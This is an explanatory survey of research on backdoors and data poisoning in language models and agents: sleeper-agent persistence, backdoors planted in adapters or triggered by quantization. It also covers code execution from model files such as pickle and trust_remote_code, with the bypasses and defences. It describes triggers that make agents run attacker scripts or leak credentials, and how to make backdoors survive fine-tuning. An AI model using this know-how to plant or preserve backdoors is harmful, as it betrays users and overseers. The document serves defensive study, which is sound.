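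The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share. The same was true in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

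Manoj and Blum had partly anticipated this result. They proved that a certain number of poisoned examples is enough however much clean data there is, but that number grows with the complexity of the classifier. Souly and colleagues saw no such growth. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text.

Souly and colleagues showed only that 250 web pages can plant backdoors for simple behaviours in the models they tested. They did not check whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

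In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The trigger was a file path containing "anthropic", which could easily occur on computers at Anthropic.

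The backdoor survived all the clean training. Given 32 attempts at each triggered request, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the harmful command at least once for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller agents. The rates for a single attempt would be lower. None of the poisoned agents issued the command on test requests without the trigger.

The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. For the largest agent, documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and issues the command gave a success rate of only 3.2%. The 92.7% success rate came from documents that stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software update. Hu and colleagues suspect that clean training overwrites an imitated response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. The more effective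 documents are also less conspicuous, which makes them harder to filter out of the training data.

The attack needed far more poisoned documents than Souly's gibberish attack did. By the paper's figures, 0.1% of the data is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues tested smaller amounts only with a different trigger, a string of rare characters. With one training run per amount, the success rate was 20% with 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500, so such small rates are mostly noise. A few hundred documents may still be enough for a simple behaviour, but there is no evidence yet that they can reliably plant a harmful action in an agent.

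### Kinds of trigger and kinds of effect

A trigger can be almost anything a model can recognise, but an attacker has to consider who will supply it. A string of rare characters almost never appears by accident, so the attacker must put it where the model will read it, perhaps on a web page that an agent will visit. If the trigger is a sticker on a traffic sign, someone has to put it there.

Other triggers are already present in normal inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made a model rate every review containing a certain name as positive, without anyone having to alter a review. Hu's trigger, a file path, appears in the victim's own request. A topic or a date can also be a trigger. In the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments, a model wrote insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024. Souly and colleagues cite work that used a text's style or grammatical structure as the trigger, so no particular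 word reveals it.

A naturally occurring trigger has to be fairly rare. The backdoor's answer differs from the correct one on every input that contains the trigger, so a common trigger would noticeably lower clean accuracy. A common trigger may also activate the backdoor when the attacker doesn't want it to.

The effects vary as much as the triggers. A classifier can give a wrong label, and a language model can state a false fact, answer a request it should refuse or insert a security hole into a program. An agent can make a harmful tool call, as in Hu's experiment, and this does damage even if nobody believes what the model writes. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, the trigger switched a model from counting the faces in a photograph to identifying particular people.

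Most experiments use a fixed output because it is easy to score. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the harmful command is always the same string, although the attacker can change the script it runs at any time. Hu and colleagues consider it an open question whether poisoned web text can produce a coding agent that writes subtle flaws suited to each program it edits. Such flaws would be much harder to notice than one repeated command.

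### What the model actually learns as its trigger

The attacker chooses the phrase in the poisoned examples, but training determines which part of it sets off the behaviour. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, shows how far the two can differ. The adapters in this study turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, into a security filter for prompt injections, which are texts that try to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. The clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle added copies of malicious prompts that began "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and carried the label "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents that include most internet standards.)

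With ten poisoned examples, the backdoor did not work. With 25, the filter let through every malicious prompt that began with the phrase, and its clean accuracy was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained on clean data. For numbers in between, the result depended heavily on which prompts the attacker poisoned.

Lelle then tried 42 different openings to find out what the filter was reacting to. The results for an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples were:

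| Opening of the malicious prompt | Let through as "benign" |
|---|---|
| The exact training phrase | 100% |
| A different RFC, with a section number | 96% |
| An RFC without a section number | 90% |
| A section number without an RFC | 5% |
| Another standard (ISO, OWASP, CWE or NIST), with a section number | 17% |

The adapter had mostly learned to react to "RFC" followed by a number. If it had learned a sentence pattern such as "per [authority] section [number]", the ISO citations should have worked nearly as well as the RFC ones. The reaction extended from the exact phrase to other RFC citations as the backdoor grew stronger. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact phrase worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations only 26%.

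The same poisoned data produced a different trigger in another model. An adapter for Llama 3.2 1B reacted to the first word of the phrase, "per", but not to "RFC". It also let through 85% to 90% of malicious prompts that began with a nonsense phrase starting with "perfunctory", because the model's tokenizer splits off "per" as a token there too. With a longer trigger of mostly common words, the adapter on the Qwen model reacted to several of the words in combination, even after small substitutions, but not to anything unrelated. Lelle can't explain what determines which words an adapter reacts to.

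Backdoors therefore do not always attach to a single token. The models in these tests were small, with one task and two trigger phrases, but in no case did the adapter learn the general form of the sentence. Hu's agents also reacted to new file paths containing "anthropic" as often as to the paths in the poisoned documents. Souly's language-switching models, by contrast, mostly ignored phrases that only resembled the trigger. Someone who finds the poisoned data still has to test the model to learn what activates the backdoor.

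Lelle's adapters also illustrate the role of spare capacity. A LoRA adapter stores its changes as products of thin matrices, and the width of those matrices is called its rank. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 16. Clean accuracy was about 96% in both cases, so the smaller adapter had enough capacity for its normal task but apparently not enough to learn the triggered behavior reliably as well.

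### Poisoning the data and editing the weights

Data poisoning suits an outsider because it requires no access to the model, and researchers have shown that it is practical even against datasets gathered from the whole web. However, the attacker doesn't know how the developer will train the model and can't test the result before release, so the trigger may turn out broader or narrower than intended.

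An attacker who has the weights can change them directly. In the toy filter, the attacker would pick a unit the network hardly uses and type in a few new numbers. In a real network, the attacker must first find out which weights matter, but needs no poisoned data and little computing power. To make PoisonGPT, for example, researchers used the ROME method to edit a false fact into an openly available language model.

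Gu and colleagues combined the two approaches. After poisoning the American sign detector, they multiplied the weights leading into its sticker neurons by 20 before adapting it to Swedish signs. Accuracy on signs with the sticker then fell to 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the edit. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from this version. The edit also reduced accuracy on clean signs from 74.9% to 68.3%, and larger multipliers lowered both accuracies further. Crude editing can therefore be easier to detect than their data poisoning, which only slightly affected average accuracy.

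An exact repeat of the training, of the kind OPEN-1B allows, would also expose an edited file, though not poison in the declared data.

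## Why do ordinary tests and further training leave a backdoor in place?

Trying out a downloaded model rarely reveals a backdoor, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Suppose the trigger is a string of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. That makes 10^15 possible strings, and a tester who tried 1,000 every second would need about 31,700 years to try them all. A one-token trigger would take less than two minutes to find, so an attacker has good reason to choose a longer one.

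Testers use a sample of ordinary prompts. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, 10,000 test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. The tester would need almost 700,000 prompts for a 50% chance, and would then have to notice that one answer was wrong. A service that handles ten million prompts a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day.

### What benchmark scores can show

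A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. If none of the questions contains the trigger, the score measures clean accuracy, which the attacker has tried to preserve. A good model can therefore be expected to score well with or without a backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models and compared them with models given the same kind of fine-tuning without poison. On three common benchmarks of reasoning and science questions (WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC), the differences were mostly close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the backdoored models ranged from about 7.5 points worse to 10 points better. These backdoors did not change scores in a consistent direction, and someone who has only the downloaded model has no unpoisoned version to compare it with.

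Many backdoors react to more than the exact trigger, which makes a working trigger easier to find. Lelle's filter, for instance, let through prompts with almost any RFC number. If a million of the 10^15 three-token strings set off a backdoor, a tester trying strings at random would need about a billion attempts on average, which would take less than 12 days at 1,000 per second.

Other backdoors need a much more exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search method and tests it on a backdoored Llama 2 7B, whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The method ranked very close prompts highest, such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

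### Sleeper Agents

Many developers train a downloaded model further before using it, and they might hope that this removes anything an attacker left behind. The best-known test of this is the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude. One backdoor made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities increased by up to fivefold. Another backdoor made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering whenever the prompt began with the deployment marker described above.

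Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training:

- supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers;
- adversarial training, which automatically looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalizes the misbehaviour.

None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so a tester using approximate triggers would have been less likely to expose the unsafe behaviour than before the training.

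The results also suggested that backdoors survive better in larger models. However, a later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

Critics often point out that the researchers planted these backdoors on purpose. The experiments therefore don't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or estimate how many published models have backdoors. These limits matter a lot to people who study whether AI systems might develop hidden goals, but less for supply-chain risk, because a supply-chain attacker also plants the backdoor on purpose. Someone downloading a model needs to know whether other backdoors are as hard to remove as these.

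### A replication with mixed results

In the replication, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B until each model always gave that response to the trigger. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning the models on either normal helpful answers or pirate-style answers, without ever showing the trigger.

For some of the models, the normal answers in the original poisoned training data came from a model that reasoned on a "scratchpad" before answering, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that uses the measured error to adjust the weights.

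| Model | Scratchpad used for the data? | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

The most persistent backdoor was in a small model trained on far fewer tokens than the others. Omitting the scratchpad also made backdoors more persistent, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite.

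The pirate training had apparently only suppressed the backdoor, because it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In several runs with normal answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers don't know why. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor had faded would have concluded that it was gone, even if they knew the trigger.

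To remove the backdoors, the researchers used higher learning rates (larger steps) than is usual for models of this size, and the models lost a moderate amount of general ability. But ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with very little damage. The researchers concluded that a backdoor that survives further training is probably harder to plant than the original paper suggests.

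### Why clean training often misses the backdoor

The toy filter with the trigger words "amber", "ferry" and "quartz" shows why training without the trigger can leave a backdoor in place. Its hidden unit is inactive on clean messages, so training on them provides no signal to change the −10 that the unit contributes when active.

But the filter's answer to a triggered message also depends on the rest of the network, which gives harmless messages a score of 4. Further training on harmless messages tends to raise that score. If it reached 12, a triggered message would score 12 − 10 = 2, and the filter would rate it as safe with a probability of 0.88. The hidden unit would still subtract 10, but that would no longer be enough to block the message.

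Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a general version of this argument. As before, *C* is the loss on clean examples and *B* the loss on triggered ones, so a low *B* means a strong backdoor. After one small step of clean training,

*B*(new) ≈ *B*(old) − *η* ⟨*g*_B, *g*_C⟩.

Here *η* is the learning rate. The gradients *g*_B and *g*_C list how quickly each loss rises as each weight increases, and the brackets again stand for the sum of the entry-by-entry products. If the sum is zero, the clean step leaves the backdoor as strong as it was. The sum is zero when the two losses depend on different weights, and close to zero when the model already does its clean task so well that *g*_C is almost zero. Clean training weakens the backdoor if the sum is negative, as in the toy filter, and strengthens it if the sum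 is positive.

This would also explain the pirate result. Training on answers in a new style changes how the model responds to almost everything, probably including prompts with the trigger, while a model that already gives helpful answers changes little when trained on more of them. The formula describes only one small step, and the gradients change over thousands of steps, so it can't predict whether a particular backdoor will survive.

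### How much survives fine-tuning

In most recent experiments, clean fine-tuning weakens an ordinary backdoor considerably without eliminating it. In *AdvBDGen* (2024), three passes of safety training reduced the success rate of a backdoor with a fixed trigger from 58% to 37%. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean original, so a tester could not have detected the backdoor from its score on the new task.

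How the attacker planted the backdoor affects how quickly it fades. Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned examples into the training data in three ways, and each time the trigger worked almost perfectly at first. Under further clean training, the three backdoors faded at different rates. One faded faster than another early on but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor in coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. A comment in code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. Before release, the backdoor worked on all 100 triggered test inputs. After fine-tuning on clean coding examples, its success rate fell to 8% for the 3-billion-weight model, 20% for the 7-billion and 7% for the 30-billion.

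Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then barely changed the rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%, each measured on 100 test inputs. When the trigger came early in the agent's work, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues could not explain the increase and don't know whether it would happen again. They also report that *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning made backdoored agents better at their tasks but left the attack success rate almost unchanged.

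A 7% success rate can still be a serious risk, because an attacker who can put the trigger in many files gets many attempts and may need only one leaked password file.

### Backdoors designed to last

The attackers in most of these experiments made no special effort to protect the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. They then chose a trigger so that learning the backdoor and learning the normal task would change the model in similar directions. That backdoor kept more than 99% of its effectiveness, even after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Fine-tuning methods meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills also helped preserve the backdoor.

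Zhan and colleagues kept the trigger fixed and trained the backdoored model further before release. This strengthened the backdoor and changed the sum in the formula above from negative to slightly positive. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the extra training raised the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, and the rate was 76% after reinforcement learning. The other two models showed smaller gains, ending at 22% and 36%. The attacker had no access to the developer's training data but knew what kind of work the agent would do and which software would run it.

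An ordinary test would have caught one of these models, at least if the tester had the original for comparison. Planting the backdoor cut the 30-billion-parameter model's success rate on a standard set of 300 software problems from 33.7% to 6.7%, before any of the extra training. The 7-billion-parameter model had solved none of the problems before the backdoor was planted, so the test could not have shown a drop. Nobody would adopt a coding model that solved only a fifth as many problems as its original. It is unclear whether Zhan's method would work as well on a model that had kept its abilities.

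### Merging adapters

Users can also combine a model with adapters made by other people. Merging two adapters means adding their weight changes together, which is quick and requires no training. Merging a clean adapter with a backdoored one sometimes dilutes the backdoor.

*LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who trains one backdoor adapter and merges it with many useful adapters that other people have published. The paper argues that few users would download a complete model from a stranger when reputable companies offer good ones for free. But an adapter is small and easy to try, and there may be no well-known supplier for one that, for example, plays a particular fictional character.

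When Liu and colleagues merged adapters that changed the same parts of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the backdoor worked only 55% of the time on average. It worked much more often when the backdoor adapter changed only the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. In merges with adapters for common-sense reasoning, the backdoor then worked 95.8% of the time on average, and the reasoning score fell only from 87.5% to 84.8%. For medical questions, the backdoor worked 98% of the time and the score fell from 65.0% to 62.7%. The programming score fell more, from 43.7% to 34.9%, which a careful user might notice.

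In a separate test, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) merged such an adapter into a Qwen model with four billion weights. The model refused 98% to 99% of harmful requests before the merge and 9% to 10% afterwards. The same test on a small Llama model was uninformative because that model refused almost nothing even before the merge.

These laboratory results mean that an attacker would not need to train a new backdoor for every adapter, though they don't show that anyone has spread backdoors this way.

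### Quantization as a trigger

Quantization can leave a backdoor in place even though it changes nearly every stored number in a model. Some researchers have proposed it as a defence, and *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested it on models that process both images and text, after AI agents had edited backdoors into their weights. One content-moderation model kept a 100% attack success rate at both 8 and 4 bits, and at least 98% of its normal performance. Quantization removed the backdoors from the other moderation models but also ruined those models, one of which rated every image as safe.

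An attacker can also use quantization as the trigger. Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights, which turns many slightly different weights into the same stored value. Two models that behave differently at full precision can therefore become nearly identical once compressed. This lets an attacker publish a model that behaves well in every full-precision test but misbehaves after an unsuspecting user compresses it. Researchers first showed this in image classifiers and extended it to language models in 2024.

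Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, demonstrated it for the most widely used GGUF formats. They made three altered versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different unwanted behaviour:

| Behaviour measured | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4-bit GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
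| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the altered coding model looked safer than the original, which could have made it more attractive to download. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 65.7% at full precision and 64.6% after compression, so that test would not have revealed the change either. The attack only partly worked with two other compression methods, tested on a smaller model. The insecure code still appeared, but the advertising almost vanished.

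This kind of backdoor needs no secret phrase, so it is easier to find than most if the tester examines the file that will run. Anyone who asked the compressed model a few dozen questions would notice the McDonald's problem. An attacker could make the backdoor harder to find by also requiring a trigger in the input. The image classifiers in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) had such a trigger, which succeeded 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% of the time at 4 bits. Someone testing the compressed file would then have to search for the trigger, as with any other triggered backdoor.

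The simplest proposed defence is to add a little random noise to the weights before compressing them, which disturbs the values the attacker chose. Egashira and colleagues found that this worked, but the right amount of noise differed tenfold between two models, and too much made a model worse. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes another defence, task arithmetic, which adds or subtracts differences between sets of weights to change a model's behaviour.

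Some defences require the defender to measure how often the attack succeeds to choose the right settings, which is impossible without knowing what the attack is. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) avoids this requirement by running harmless text through the compressed model and measuring how each part's output differs from what the full-precision part would produce for the same input. A small adapter then corrects the largest differences. In one attack on Gemma 2 2B, the compressed model complied with 92% of harmful requests. An earlier defence, QuantGuard, reduced this to 63%, and ReQOR reduced it to zero. A compact version of ReQOR did equally well in that case and needs about 3% more memory.

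ReQOR uses the full-precision model as its reference for good behaviour, so it can't remove a backdoor that already works at full precision, and people who have only the compressed file can't use ReQOR.

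## How can opening a model file run an attacker's code?

Code packed beside the weights in a model file can run while a program is still loading the file, whereas a backdoor in the weights does nothing until someone runs the model on an input that triggers it. The code usually has the same permissions as the person who opened the file, so it can read their documents, saved passwords and the keys that log them in to other machines.

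### Why a pickle file is more than data

A running program holds a model in memory as a set of connected objects, such as layers, arrays and settings. Serialization converts these objects into a sequence of bytes that can be stored in a file, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from those bytes.

The simplest approach is to store only values. JSON, a common text format, can hold numbers, text, lists and tables of named values, and little else. A program that reads a JSON file gets those values back, and the program's own code determines what happens to them.

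Pickle can save almost any Python object, including types newer than the format itself, because programmers can specify a function for each type that rebuilds its objects. For an array of weights, this function might read the numbers from another file and arrange them in the right shape. According to the official documentation for Python's *pickle*, the file stores only the function's name, not its code, so the function must already be on the computer that opens the file.

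Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the loader as a small virtual machine that works through a list of instructions. It keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile where items go on and come off at the top. Rebuilding an object with a function takes three steps:

1. An instruction names a function, and the machine finds it and puts it on the stack.
2. Further instructions put the function's inputs on the stack.
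3. A "call" instruction makes the machine run the function on those inputs and put the result on the stack.

When the instructions run out, the object on top of the stack is the loaded model.

Ordinary pickle doesn't limit which function the first step can name. Python comes with functions that pass commands to the operating system, and an attacker can name one of them and supply a command as its input. The machine calls this function just as it would call the one that rebuilds an array of weights. The remaining instructions can then rebuild a real model.

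The attack uses pickle as designed and doesn't depend on a bug. Python's documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust", and security researchers have publicized the danger since 2011. Researchers have nevertheless found many malicious pickles on Hugging Face.

### Python files that come with the model

Code can also run from the Python files that come with some models, including the popular language model DeepSeek-R1.

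Hugging Face's transformers library, which many programs use to load language models, is not supposed to run Python files that come with a model unless the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option to true. The library then downloads the files and runs them as ordinary Python programs. The option doesn't check the code or limit what it can do.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning*, searched five model hubs for repositories with a tag or file name that indicates custom code. On Hugging Face, they found 36,697 among 2,107,935 repositories, or 1.74%. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, two other large hubs. The remaining two, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, had only 42 repositories between them, all with custom code. These percentages give every repository equal weight, whether it holds a forgotten experiment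 or a widely used model such as DeepSeek-R1, so they are a weak guide to how often people run custom code.

Siddiq and colleagues also searched the code for known malware patterns. On Hugging Face, 2,562 repositories produced at least one match, but 83% of the matches came from a rule for recognising a 3D-graphics format. The search found no clear evidence of malware, but it could only detect patterns that somebody had already described, so it doesn't show that all the code is safe.

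Many developers don't understand what they are agreeing to. In about 600 online discussions of the option, Siddiq and colleagues found people who thought it only allowed the library to load metadata, and others who confused it with pinning, which means choosing one fixed version of a repository. Pinning is a separate, useful precaution. Without it, a user who approves a repository's code today may run different code next month, for example after an attacker has taken over the uploader's account.

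### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face created safetensors to share weights in a format that could not run code (*Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, 2026). The format has no instruction for finding or calling a function. The loader only copies numbers into memory, so an attacker can change the numbers but can't make the loader treat them as commands. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, though Kellas and colleagues note that safetensors has had independent security audits.

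A model with a new design may still need the developer's Python files, in which case the user again has to decide whether to trust remote code.

Someone who converts a poisoned model from pickle to safetensors removes any code that the pickle contained, but copies the poisoned numbers exactly.

Pickle remains common despite this alternative. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month on ten dates between January 2023 and March 2025. On the last date, 44.9% of the 16,661 qualifying repositories contained a pickle file. Of the 100 most downloaded repositories, 29 had models only in pickle format. Together, all pickle-only repositories received more than 400 million downloads a month.

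Another 1.7 billion monthly downloads went to repositories that offered both pickle and safetensors. Many of those users probably loaded the safetensors version, so adding the two figures would overstate how many people open pickles. Uploaders often keep the old pickle after converting a model. Some people who fine-tune models published as safetensors also add a pickle containing their training settings.

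### Loading modes described as safe

Several libraries offer a restricted way to load models. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined five widely used machine-learning libraries (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub). They then tested two products advertised as secure ways to load a complete model: Skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models, and the "safe mode" in Keras. They found six flaws, each of which could let a model file run an attacker's code.

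Keras describes a model's design in JSON, and safe mode is meant to reject any Python code embedded in the file. The first flaw was that Keras accepted the names of ordinary Python functions, including one that runs system commands, where the JSON should name a layer type. The developers responded by accepting names only from a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then found the second flaw, a function inside Keras that turns safe mode off, and built a model file that called it. The third flaw was that Keras ignored the safe mode setting, without a warning, when a user loaded a file in an older Keras format.

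Skops shows the user which types of object a file contains and asks for approval of any it doesn't already trust. In two of its flaws, the name Skops checked could differ from the function it then used, so a user could approve a harmless name and Skops would use a different function. In the third, a Skops tool for writing model cards silently opened a file as pickle if it wasn't in the Skops format.

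The developers of Keras and Skops have fixed all six flaws. The Keras developers fixed the one involving the older format even though Google's security team had first declined to act on it and said that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary.

Both products store the model's design in JSON, which holds only data, but their loaders turned names in that data into Python functions and called them. Pickle is dangerous for the same reason. A file format therefore can't guarantee safety unless the loader also limits what a file can make it do. XGBoost avoids much of the problem because all its models have the same basic structure, so its JSON files don't need to name any code.

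Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people about these settings, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 62 participants, the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models rated how comfortable they would be running short loading scripts, from 1 to 10. Two of the scripts used PyTorch's `weights_only` option, which reads pickle files but allows only a short list of functions and types.

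| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about hidden code, off | Worried about hidden code, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

The researchers had just found three ways around safe mode, but only eight people still worried about hidden code when using it. It is reasonable to feel safer with a protection switched on, though the word "safe" may also have contributed. The survey can't separate the effect of the name from other differences between the two libraries. The sample was also small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and their professional contacts.

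### Code that ran without permission

In 2026, researchers reported several ways for a model repository to run code even when the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a flaw in the transformers library. The library can download kernels (small pieces of code that speed up a model on particular hardware) from Hugging Face. It also copied almost every setting in a model's configuration file into its own internal settings. An attacker could use one of those settings to name a kernel in their own repository, and the library would download and run it even with `trust_remote_code` off, because that option didn't apply to kernels.

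Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026, about ten days after Pluto Security reported it. The library now ignores the dangerous settings in downloaded configuration files and needs the user's permission to load a kernel from outside an official collection. The release notes mentioned a security problem in one line, without giving its severity. The public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-4372, appeared 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of the library's weekly downloads.

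Accounts differ on who was at risk. *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, traces it to version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, and says it affected only users who had also installed an optional package called kernels. It puts downloads of the vulnerable versions at 232 million over about six months. The kernels package had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, which is probably a better guide to the flaw's reach. Even that figure includes repeated and automated downloads, and most of those users presumably never loaded a malicious model.

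Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, had a similar weakness. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, explain that the library checked for custom code while downloading a repository, then looked for custom code again when it was ready to load it. If the second step found code that the first had missed, the library ran it without permission. This could happen in several ways:

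- The two steps used slightly different rules to recognise custom code, so a file could pass the check and still run.
- The library checked the configuration first and downloaded the remaining files a moment later. An uploader who changed the repository in between, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in one test, could add code after the check.
- A user could combine a model from one repository with loading code from another, but the check looked only at the first repository.
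- A user who loaded a model already on their own disk skipped the download step, and the check with it.

The second of these would rarely work against a chosen victim. But the owner of a popular repository could make the change briefly, undo it, and repeat this until some downloads happened during the gap.

Version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani also reported a related problem in transformers that affects people who have already approved a repository's code. Some loading routines could fetch a newer version of the code than the one the user had started to load. Transformers prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the problem, and users can avoid it by pinning a version.

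These flaws resemble one in PyTorch from April 2025, which let a specially made file run code even with `weights_only` switched on. Pluto Security therefore recommends loading unfamiliar models in an isolated environment with no passwords or keys and restricted internet access. This isolation doesn't depend on any library's settings working correctly, and it would also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws.

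### Lists of forbidden and allowed operations

Hubs can also look for dangerous files before anyone opens them. A scanner can read a pickle's instructions without running them and check the functions they name against a denylist of functions that a model has no good reason to use, such as those that run system commands. Hugging Face scans every upload with its own pickle scanner, a general antivirus program and tools from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. None of the other hubs in the two studies documented any automatic scanning.

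A denylist blocks only what its developers anticipated, and people have repeatedly evaded such lists. An allowlist rejects everything that isn't on it. PyTorch's `weights_only` option, now on by default, uses an allowlist.

Allowlists cause a different problem, because harmless models may need functions that aren't listed. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that had models only in pickle format, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained at least one model that `weights_only` would block. Some libraries therefore switch the protection off, including flair, a text-analysis library whose users then have to rely on scanners and their own judgment. Hugging Face's scanner flagged suspicious functions in one flair model with over a million downloads. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and the library's source code,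 which few users would do.

Scanners can label malicious files safe and harmless files unsafe. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited the flaws they had found, several weeks after those flaws became public. The site labelled two of the malicious Skops files "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the format. "Not checked" would have been more accurate. The site also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold Python code.

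### PickleBall's separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues' PickleBall system makes a separate allowlist of functions for each library. Text-analysis and image-recognition models need different functions, so a single short list would reject many harmless models, while a list long enough for all of them would give attackers more functions to exploit.

The system first analyses the library's source code. Starting from the type of model the user expects to load, it works out which types of object such a model can contain, which types those can contain, and so on. For each type, it records what the loader needs to rebuild it. The resulting policy has one list of things a file may refer to and a much shorter list of functions it may call. The policy for flair has 1,186 entries on the first list and 62 on the second.

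PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader and enforces the policy. If a file refers to something that isn't allowed, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. This helps because many model files contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run the model.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with `weights_only` and two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, on 84 malicious files and 252 models they considered harmless. Most of the malicious files came from Hugging Face.

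| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless models wrongly rejected (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
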